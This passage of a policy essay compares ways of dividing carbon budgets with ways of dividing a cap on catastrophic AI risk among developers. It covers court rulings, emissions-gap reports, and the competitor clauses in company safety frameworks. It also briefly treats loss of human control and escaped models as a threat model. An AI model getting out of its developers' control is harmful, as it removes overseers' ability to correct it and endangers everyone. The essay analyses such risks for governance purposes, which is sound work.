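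Locke's condition is also a problem for Bovens's argument. Under a fixed total, every tonne that one country emits leaves less for the others, so early emitters did not leave "enough and as good". They could reply that they couldn't have known this. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) mentions the same reply as an objection to historical responsibility. This reply is partly convincing for the nineteenth century, but people have emitted more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide since the IPCC's first report in 1990, and an investor who built a coal plant in 2005 can't claim ignorance.

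The argument from transition costs is stronger, but it doesn't justify giving countries shares of the budget in proportion to their emissions. A country that needs time to replace its power stations has a case for cutting emissions more slowly at first, and a poor country has a case for financial help. The United States can afford the transition more easily than most. Political feasibility gives poorer countries a reason to accept a bad deal if the alternative is no agreement, but it doesn't make the deal fair.

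### Grandfathering inside other formulas

Much of the dispute concerns formulas that include grandfathering but aren't labelled that way. Contraction and convergence, which supporters usually present as a path to equality, divides only part of the budget by population, and how much depends on the convergence date. Suppose the world cuts emissions in a straight line to zero over about 48 years, which uses up the 2°C budget, and per-person shares become equal after 24 years. About 42 percent of the total is then allocated in proportion to present emissions. If shares become equal only in the final year, the figure is two thirds. Under the 1.5°C budget, emissions would have to reach zero after about seven years, before a convergence date 24 years away, and about 90 percent of the budget would be allocated by grandfathering.

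Raupach and colleagues say openly that they mix shares based on emissions with shares based on population, but readers may still take the midpoint as neutral. When van den Berg and colleagues asked their co-authors how to weight the two, seven of nine chose an even split. Some called it a sensible default when one has no reason to prefer either side, or said the middle was safe. A respondent who leaned slightly towards population called grandfathering "a poor excuse for continuing to act irresponsibly". For anyone who agrees with Caney, the even split is a compromise between a fair rule and an unfair one. In the worked example, it gives the United States 78 billion tonnes, twice its equal per capita share.

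If each country cuts its own past emissions by the same percentage, countries that emitted more per person can keep emitting more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most targets for industrial countries as percentages of their 1990 emissions. If the United States and India both halved their emissions today, the average American would still emit 7 tonnes a year and the average Indian 1.1.

Methods that use baselines give larger shares to countries that are expected to emit more, much as grandfathering gives larger shares to countries that already emit more. Under the ability-to-pay formula, if two countries are equally rich and one has a baseline twice as high, it receives twice the share. Greenhouse development rights also subtract from a baseline, so if two countries have the same index, the one with the higher forecast receives a larger share. The bankruptcy approach treats projected emissions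 as claims, so a country that plans to burn more coal has a larger claim on what remains after the guaranteed minimum.

Averaging different views to be even-handed can also favour rich countries. The average of the three American shares in the table is −55 billion tonnes, but without grandfathering it would be −141 billion. Kartha and colleagues objected to studies that shift the whole range in this way by including grandfathering as one of several views.

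### What courts have required

Courts have begun to ask governments for national totals but have been reluctant to choose a rule for dividing the global budget. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on a range of cuts that the IPCC had reported for developed countries as a group, and did not calculate a Dutch share of a global budget.

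In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required a clearer plan for cutting emissions after 2030. It considered an estimate by the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, based on its share of the world's population. The emissions that the law allowed up to 2030 would have used up most of this. The court found the estimate too uncertain to be a strict limit, but serious enough that the legislature had to take it into account.

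The European Court of Human Rights took up the question in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, decided in April 2024. An association of older Swiss women argued that heatwaves threatened their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It said the gaps in Swiss law included a failure to quantify national limits on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

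The Swiss government had replied that there was no established method for calculating a national budget. The court rejected this excuse and cited the German ruling with approval. It also noted the association's estimate that an equal per capita share would give Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes from 2020, for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Under its planned cuts, Switzerland would use this up by about 2034. The judges observed that Switzerland was therefore allowing itself more than even an equal per capita share. They did not order it to adopt that rule, so a government must quantify its budget but can still argue for its own method.

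In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what countries owe one another over climate change. Such opinions carry great authority but, unlike judgments, do not bind countries. The court held that a country's freedom to choose its own target under the Paris Agreement is limited. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the targets must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard for each country varies with its historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances. These factors resemble the grounds for historical responsibility and ability to pay, but the court did not weight them or calculate shares.

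Carbon Brief reports that the United States is withdrawing from the UN climate convention. According to the International Court of Justice, countries outside the climate treaties still have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. That duty doesn't specify how many tonnes a country may emit either.

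## What would the same rules give to AI developers?

A regulator could apply the carbon rules to AI developers, with computing power or past risk in place of emissions. The following case is invented.

Suppose a regulator caps the cumulative hazard from frontier AI over the next ten years at 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Developers A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of frontier computing power. An entrant, D, has money and researchers but no frontier computing power yet. Two of the rules need more information. Assessors estimate that earlier models from A, B and C carried cumulative hazards of 0.004, 0.0015 and 0.0005, while D has never run a frontier model. A employs 120 safety researchers, B 60, C 40 and D 30.

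| Rule | A | B | C | D (entrant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 0.0050 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| Equal shares per developer | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Historical responsibility | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0040 |
| Ability to pay | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |

Under historical responsibility, each developer gets a quarter of 0.016 (the 0.01 plus the past hazard of 0.006), minus its own past hazard. Under ability to pay, the shares in the table are inversely proportional to safety staff, which is used as a rough measure of how easily a developer can reduce its risk. The formula for countries also uses a baseline, but the table leaves it out because D could inflate its own forecast.

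### Incumbents and the entrant

Grandfathering leaves D with nothing, so it could not train a frontier model even if it had found a much safer way to do so. A poor country at least gets a small share under this rule, because every country emits something. Delegation Risk identifies the same problem with giving a company with 20 percent of deployed computing power 20 percent of the risk budget, which rewards incumbents and penalises new entrants. If developers expected the rule, they would also hurry to buy chips before the date when the regulator counts them, which would speed up the race that the budget is supposed to slow.

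Computing power is also only a rough proxy for risk. The regulator could grandfather by past hazard instead, but that would favour whoever had been most reckless. With the estimates above, A would get two thirds of the budget.

AI developers can hardly claim, as some early emitters can, that they invested in good faith before they knew of any danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. Those who invested in frontier AI after such warnings could have expected that governments might restrict it.

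A regulator could soften grandfathering by reserving a tenth of the budget for entrants, which would give D 0.001 and leave A with 0.0045. Delegation Risk suggests a version of contraction and convergence that starts from current allocations and moves to a more principled division as safety methods mature. If the rule moved steadily from grandfathering to equal shares over the ten years, with the same total each year, D would receive 0.00125. But only 4 percent of that would come in the first two years, so if the most important development happened then, D would get most of its share after the competition had been decided.

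Equal shares let D in at once, but they also reward A for splitting in two. If it did, there would be five developers with 0.002 each, and A's two halves would together hold 0.004 instead of 0.0025. If A split into ten companies, those companies would hold 77 percent of the budget. Equal per capita shares of carbon don't have this flaw, because splitting a country in two doesn't create any people. The version in Delegation Risk, which gives every AI system an equal share, would be even easier to exploit, since a developer could release the same model under several names.

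The regulator could count companies under common ownership as one, which would stop the crudest splits. It would be harder to decide how to treat a start-up run by A's former staff if A owned 30 percent of it and rented computing power to it. Equal shares also discourage mergers. If B and C combined, they would have a third of the budget instead of half, even if having fewer competitors made everyone race less. Because anyone can register a company and claim a share, the regulator would also have to decide how large a company must be to count as a developer.

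### Charging for risks that did no harm

Historical responsibility gives A nothing because of the risk from its past models. Those models never caused a catastrophe, and they no longer endanger anyone if A has shut them down and nobody has stolen them. A could complain that the regulator is penalizing it for an accident that didn't happen.

The other developers could answer that A put everyone in danger and kept the profits and the lead. Laws do sometimes punish people for taking risks that caused no harm, such as driving home drunk without an accident. However, the police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, while A's 0.004 is a judgement that assessors may have made years after the event.

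Suppose new research shows that A's old models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the assessors reduce A's past hazard to zero, its share rises from zero to 0.003, equal to D's and larger than B's or C's. If they go by what A could have known at the time, its share stays at zero. Suppose instead that the assessors decide the old models were more dangerous than anyone thought, with a hazard of 0.006. A's share then becomes −0.0015. A can't remove past hazard, so it could only shut down or pay others to reduce their hazard.

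David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, favours something close to the opposite of historical responsibility. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he thinks product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which works for many faulty products. But no company could pay for a permanent loss of human control, and there might be no functioning court to order it to. Liability would therefore give a developer too little reason to avoid a small chance of such a disaster.

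Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that companies that fail to take reasonable care should be liable in proportion to their fault. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient. Historical responsibility could also be limited to fault. The regulator would then reduce A's share only for risks that A took carelessly by the standards of the time, not for those a careful developer would also have taken. This would be fairer to A, but the assessors would have to judge its past conduct as well as its past hazard.

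### Should a careful developer get less?

Under ability to pay, A has the most safety researchers and gets a quarter of what D gets. Delegation Risk describes this as the AI parallel to asking more of rich countries. Advanced safety teams would get smaller budgets because they are able to verify their systems, while early-stage projects would get larger ones because they need flexibility. This makes sense for carbon because a rich country can replace its coal plants more easily, and doing so does not make it less able to replace them.

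The rule gives AI developers a bad incentive. If A dismissed half of its safety researchers, its share would rise from 0.001 to 0.0018. The regulator could avoid this by using revenue to measure ability to pay, but a developer that earned more because customers trusted its safety record would still get a smaller share.

The division also affects how much useful work the budget allows. Suppose each new model from A adds a hazard of 0.0001, while a comparable model from D adds 0.0008. The shares in the table would let A build ten models and D five, while equal shares would let A build 25 and D three. Equal shares allow more models for the same total risk because they give more of the budget to A, whose models each add less hazard.

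Equal ceilings therefore already reward care. The AI Futures Project relies on this in proposing the same monthly limit for every company. It expects this to encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient, and to advance capabilities when they have a strong argument that doing so is safe. A regulator who wanted only the most development for the risk would go further and give A the entire budget, enough for 100 models. One company would then control frontier AI, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

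A developer might also argue that it deserves credit because its presence makes the whole industry safer. Amodei says Anthropic's founders hoped that the overall risk from AI would be lower with the company than without it, because it would publish safety methods and get rivals to copy its practices. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". No one can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so a regulator would do better to give credit for particular contributions, such as a published safety method that other developers use.

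### Who has a claim to the budget?

All four rules assume that the budget should be divided among developers. Carbon budgets are divided among countries, whose governments represent people who both use energy and suffer from warming. Governments represent these people imperfectly, since some are undemocratic, future generations have no vote, and much of the damage falls on people in other countries. Still, an Indian negotiator who asks for a larger share does so on behalf of 1.5 billion people.

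Developer A represents its owners, staff and customers. If A causes a catastrophe, nearly all the victims will be people with no say in its decisions. Some companies have broader aims. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against profit. But the public can't choose or remove those directors.

This is a common complaint about AI companies' plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

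If the people at risk hold the claim, the rule closest to equal per capita carbon shares would give an equal share to every person rather than to every developer. Dividing a total hazard of 0.01 among 8.3 billion people gives each about 1.2 × 10^-12. Developers would then have to ask people for their shares, but this would be a poor way to obtain consent. People can protect themselves from a shared danger only by deciding together, because one person who refused to sell would lower the total hazard by about a trillionth and would still face the risk from the shares everyone else had sold.

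The public could instead own the whole budget and let a government or international body manage it. Governments treat radio frequencies this way, licensing companies to use them for a set period and under conditions while keeping public control. For AI, the regulator could grant shares to the developers it considers safest and most useful, or auction them and spend the proceeds on the public. It could also leave some of the budget unused. In the invented case, D could bid for a share but might lose to A, which has more money. Delegation Risk notes that auctions are efficient but put small players at a disadvantage.

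A company that has built its business under grandfathering may regard its share as property and ask for compensation when the regulator reduces it. Under public ownership, a company with a two-year licence has a weaker case. If A's models turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the regulator could decline to renew its licence and give the share to someone else.

Some people would object that no government may grant such permission. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1 percent chance of it would equal an average loss of 83 million lives. A government has no right to let a company kill 83 million people for profit, and on this view it has no right to sell an equivalent risk either. Nobody owns other people's lives in the way that someone could conceivably own the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon.

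Without limits, this argument forbids too much, including airports, which put the people under their flight paths at some small risk. Its defenders can reply that people near airports also fly, whereas a few companies create AI risk and everyone bears it.

A ceiling on risk also doesn't have to give developers a right to create that much risk. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour doesn't entitle a driver to go at 50 in fog. Someone who thinks no risk is acceptable could support a ceiling of 1 percent if the alternative were no limit, while opposing any scheme that let developers own or sell shares of the permitted risk. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful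 AI first.

Dividing the budget among countries first would give people at risk some representation. Delegation Risk says carbon budgets pass from a global limit to countries and then to sectors and companies, although its own version for AI goes straight from the total to sectors. If the budget were divided by population, the United States would receive 0.00042 of the 0.01 and India 0.00178. If A, B and C were all American, they would have to share less than a twentieth of the budget or buy more from countries with no frontier developers, which could refuse to sell. The United States would probably not agree to this. The AI Futures Project suggests instead that the United States set its own target and relax it if China speeds up. A shared budget would do the opposite, because extra risk from China would leave less for the United States.

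### What the benefits can justify

Countries that ask for a larger carbon share can point to basic needs. A family that burns fuel to cook, for example, has no immediate alternative. Training a frontier model doesn't meet a basic need in this way, but AI developers can still point to large benefits.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. For someone with such a disease, a delay could matter as much as a lack of fuel does to a poor household. Amodei also expects AI to help defend against carelessly built or maliciously used AI, and he suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biomedical progress could help protect against biological threats.

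These benefits are less certain than the benefit of a cooked meal. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, quotes Amodei admitting that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Faster frontier development also may not be the quickest way to deliver them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI could overload the system unless governments reform it. If trials and approvals cause most of the delay, reforming them could help patients sooner than a stronger model would, without using any of the risk budget.

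The need also belongs to different people. A household that needs to cook produces the emissions itself, but a patient who needs a cure doesn't develop the model behind it and has no reason to care whether A or D did. The prospect of new cures can therefore justify a larger total budget, or a larger share for whichever developer can produce them at the least risk, but it doesn't entitle A to half the budget just because A already owns half the chips.

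Economic growth is an even weaker argument unless its gains are widely shared. Poor countries ask to emit carbon so that their own people can escape poverty. Amodei warns that AI could bring very fast growth and very high inequality, and proposes measures such as tax-funded income support. Without such measures, a developer that cites growth would be asking everyone to accept a risk for gains that might go mostly to its own investors.

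The argument from defence is partly circular. Developer A may need to build powerful AI to protect people from developer B's, and B may say the same about A. If both receive larger shares for that reason, the total hazard rises and each has a stronger argument for a larger share. A regulator could accept the argument for dangers that exist whatever the developers do, such as natural pandemics or AI built outside its jurisdiction, but it would have little reason to do so for dangers it could limit directly.

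### The charge of regulatory capture

In the December 2026 Axios column by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks criticizes Amodei's 30 November plan as regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage, for example to keep competitors out. Amodei wants the US Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

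Sacks calls these requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had raised a similar worry in July. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

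Much of the dispute is about which developers the rules would cover. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). After Amodei's November essay, he returned to the threshold, which he put at about one-hundredth of the computing power used to train leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports.

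Amodei answered the general charge in August, before he published this plan. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn agrees with him on the principle and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small ones.

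According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates said Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it. This criticism doesn't refute Sacks, because a bill could be both too weak on large companies and too expensive for small ones.

Fixed costs are more likely to keep entrants out when they are large relative to the other costs of entry. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety testing for training runs of more than $100 million is not a meaningful barrier compared with the cost of computing power. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but make a $1 million run six times as expensive. Sacks's objection is therefore strong if the rules cover small models, but weak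 if they cover only very expensive ones.

A threshold fixed in computing operations will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, as Sacks expects. The government could instead define the frontier relative to the leading models, but then a model as dangerous as today's best would become exempt once the leading models were far enough ahead of it. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those people can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

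Under a cap on total risk, the regulator would also have to deduct the hazard of exempt developers from the cap before dividing the rest among A, B, C and D. The large developers would then give up part of their budget to smaller ones, so it would be hard to call the exemption regulatory capture.

Amodei's plan doesn't divide a risk budget, and its requirements would restrict D less than some of the rules in the invented case. D could pay for an audit and train its model if the government didn't block it, whereas under grandfathering it couldn't train a frontier model unless an incumbent sold it a share.

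## What happens when each party sets its own share?

Any rule for dividing a budget needs someone with the authority to apply it. Nobody has that authority over countries' emissions, and after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, climate negotiators turned to voluntary pledges from every country. *A short history of the successes and failures of the international climate change negotiations* calls these pledges "the basic backbone" of the Paris Agreement. Nobody adjusts them to add up to a global limit. Similarly, each AI company decides for itself how much risk to accept.

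### The gap between the pledges and the limits

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up countries' pledges every year and compares the total with what the temperature limits require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if countries kept all their current pledges. Emissions would have to fall by 45 percent for warming to peak at about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then have roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

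Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 shortfall at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, counting pledges that depend on outside help. The shortfall for staying below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, also projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Countries that set their own shares can also take them back, and UNEP's projections are worse than a year ago partly because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement.

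The gap of 16 billion tonnes would be 25 billion under UNEP's earlier method, which measured it against a path that barely exceeded 1.5°C. UNEP changed the benchmark because countries have emitted too much for that path to remain possible. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, stresses that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. He also notes that the countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve.

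Still, the pledges may have helped. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate summit, notes that some projections made before the Paris Agreement put warming above 4°C. But solar and wind power also grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pledges.

### If everyone chooses the most convenient rule

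A government can make a weak pledge and still call it fair, because it can choose among several rules of fairness. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018), in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, estimated how much warming this freedom could lead to. They took a global emissions scenario that keeps warming well below 2°C, divided it among countries by five different rules, and gave each country the least demanding of its five shares. Together, these shares matched the world's 2030 emissions under the pledges of the time. If countries kept choosing this way, the median estimate of warming in 2100 would be 2.3°C.

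The match is only between world totals, so it does not show that governments compared rules before making their pledges, or that each country's pledge fits one of the five rules. But the 2.3°C figure shows that the world could miss the target even if every country followed one of these rules.

The earlier figures for the United States and India show how the claims can exceed the budget. Of the 913 billion tonnes for fossil emissions, the United States would get its largest share, 117 billion, under grandfathering, and India would get its largest, 420 billion, under historical responsibility. The rest of the world, if it chose as a single bloc, would also prefer historical responsibility, which gives it 813 billion. The three claims add up to 1,350 billion tonnes, 48 percent more than the budget. If the countries in that bloc chose separately, they would claim at least as much in total.

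The same thing happens with the four invented AI developers dividing a total hazard of 0.01. A and B would choose grandfathering, while C and D would do best under historical responsibility. Each could call its own share fair, but together the four would claim 0.0155.

Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen suggest correcting for this by letting countries choose their own rules but apply them to a stricter temperature goal. If each country aimed for 1.3°C by its favourite rule, the world could stay well below 2°C, and if each aimed for 1.1°C, the world could limit warming to 1.5°C. A regulator could likewise ask each of the four developers to apply its chosen rule to a risk budget of about 0.0058 instead of 0.01, and their claims would then add up to roughly 0.01. This works only if the list of acceptable rules is fixed, because a developer could otherwise undo the correction by inventing a new rule,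 such as shares in proportion to the diseases each developer expects to cure.

The two researchers also used the method to rate the individual pledges of 2018. Warming would have reached 2.6°C if other countries had taken India's pledge as their benchmark, 3.2°C if they had taken the European Union's, and 4°C if they had taken the American one.

### Company frameworks and their competitor clauses

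Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply once a model has them. Thirteen organisations had such a framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London.

Each framework covers one company's models, and no rule adds up the risks that all the companies accept. Adding them up would also be harder than adding up climate pledges. Countries pledge amounts of emissions, so UNEP can total them and calculate a gap, but AI companies mostly describe capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, instead of giving amounts that could be added.

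Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared the company's risk with its competitors'. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By May 2025 the condition was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

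OpenAI added a similar clause with more conditions in April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Two companies that both followed this last condition could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. A third company without it could still lead both to weaken theirs to just above its own level. The corresponding passage in Anthropic's policy did not require its safeguards to stay stronger than a competitor's.

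Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still allowed itself weaker security for a model if public models with weak security were at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon compared the help a model gives with the help people could already get from other tools.

Meta went further by building the comparison into its definition of danger. In its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other model instead. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

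### The arithmetic of marginal risk

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the amount a developer adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent, so the total risk is 99.2 percent. With two developers, it would be 96 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, and the three sum to 9.6 points.

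The other 89.6 points come from futures in which at least two developers would each have caused the catastrophe. Removing any one developer would not prevent it in those futures, so they count toward nobody's marginal risk. If each of n developers has probability p of causing the catastrophe, each one's marginal risk is p(1 − p)^(n−1). These marginal risks add up to the probability that exactly one developer would cause a catastrophe.

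| Risk of each of three developers | Total risk | Marginal risk of each | Sum of marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 9.6 points |

The marginal figures nearly sum to the total when risks are low, because two developers would rarely both fail, but they become useless as a limit when risks are high. If a regulator capped each developer's marginal risk at 5 percentage points, three developers with a 10 percent risk each would break the rule, but they would comply if each developer's risk rose to 80 percent.

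Measuring risk as hazard removes this problem when the risks are independent, because a developer's hazard doesn't depend on how dangerous its competitors are. An 80 percent probability is a hazard of 1.61, so the three developers have a total hazard of 4.83, and each is responsible for a third of it.

Courts have faced a similar problem of shared responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions all five would still be liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together.

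### When the comparison with competitors is reasonable

The best argument for using marginal risk is that a developer cannot remove the risk that others cause. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, expensive safeguards on a second model may protect nobody, and the developer could instead spend the money on research that makes both models safer. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, because testers can compare two models without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

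For misuse, however, this argument depends on three conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful:

- The terrorist has to know that the less protected model exists and can help.
- Switching to it has to be easy, even if it needs special hardware or technical skill.
- Using both models must be no more dangerous than using one.

They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together.

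The argument for competitor clauses is weaker still for a loss of human control. A terrorist may need only one model, but every model that might escape its developer's control adds to the risk. If one such model carries a 1 percent risk, a second, independent model with the same risk raises the total to 1.99 percent. Two escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. Competitor clauses are therefore least justified for the kind of catastrophe that an AI risk budget is mainly meant to limit.

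A company would also have to judge its competitor correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards although it had not established whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic would know much less about a competitor's model, and some of that competitor's safeguards might be secret. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to settle such doubts in its own favour.

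Other industries seldom accept the excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival has killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to set a minimum standard, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Research on viruses is a closer precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk, but those laboratories are under strict public supervision.

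The argument from small contributions is also less plausible for one frontier AI developer among ten than for one driver among a billion. If ten equally dangerous developers create a total risk of human extinction that nobody should accept, each one's marginal risk is about a tenth of the total when the risks are low, and that may well be unacceptable too.

A company can also make its marginal risk look small by taking smaller steps. Suppose it allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. It could not release a model that adds a full point, but it could add the same amount through ten releases, each a little more dangerous than the last. If three companies did this, the total would rise by about 3 points while every release stayed within the limit. As with UNEP's emissions gap, the measured increase stays small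 because the benchmark keeps getting worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep".

A fixed baseline, such as a world with no frontier models, would prevent this. So would a monthly limit like the one the AI Futures Project wants governments to impose, because dividing an advance into smaller steps doesn't change the monthly total.

### Can a developer's marginal risk be negative?

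If Anthropic makes AI safer overall, as Amodei hoped it would, the company's marginal risk is below zero. This is possible if the outcome depends on which developer builds a very powerful system first. Suppose two careless developers are equally likely to be first, and whichever is first has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 20 percent. If a careful developer with a 5 percent risk joins them and all three are equally likely to be first, the total falls to 15 percent.

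The newcomer's presence may also make the other two hurry. If that raises their risk from 20 to 30 percent, the total becomes 21.7 percent, and the careful developer has made things worse by joining. Joining breaks even if their risk rises to 27.5 percent. Whether it helps therefore depends on how much the others hurry, which the developer can't observe in advance and has an interest in underestimating.

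If every developer can cause a catastrophe separately, a newcomer with a 5 percent risk adds to the total risk even if it is more careful than the others. It could avoid this by making the others safer, for example by publishing its methods. Meeting the same safety standard as everyone else would not lower the total either.

Marginal risk is a sensible guide for a developer that has to act alone and can't influence others, but a poor standard for an industry, because developers can act together. In the example with three 80 percent risks, the first developer to stop lowers the total risk by only 3.2 percentage points, the second by 16, and the third by 80. Each could correctly say that stopping alone would achieve little, and if all three reasoned this way, they would all continue even though catastrophe was almost certain.

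Countries have less of an excuse than AI developers for waiting until others act, since a tonne of emissions that one country avoids prevents about the same warming whether or not others cut too. For developers facing high risks, a promise to stop or strengthen safeguards if competitors do the same would be worth far more than a promise to act alone. The competitor clauses of 2025 mostly did the opposite, letting a company do less when others did less.

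## Could developers buy and sell shares of the risk?

Every rule for dividing a budget leaves some parties with more than they need and others with less. Climate policy addresses this with tradable permits. A government caps total emissions, issues one permit per tonne, and lets companies buy and sell them. If this worked for AI risk, developer D, which got nothing under grandfathering in the invented case, could buy a share, and a poor initial division would matter less.

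### How trading lowers the cost of a cap

The Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968. A public authority would fix the total waste that companies could put into each waterway and create transferable rights to discharge that amount. Montgomery developed the theory in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of these early ideas, Montgomery established that a permit market meets a pollution target at the lowest total cost. Each company cuts emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost more than a permit. Since all companies face the same permit price, the last tonne costs each the same to cut, and no other division of the cuts would be cheaper.

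Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes and the government issues 100 permits, so they must cut 100 tonnes between them. Cutting x tonnes costs the first firm x²/2 euros and the second firm, which has older equipment, 2x² euros. If each gets 50 permits and can't trade them, the first firm spends €1,250 and the second €5,000, or €6,250 in all.

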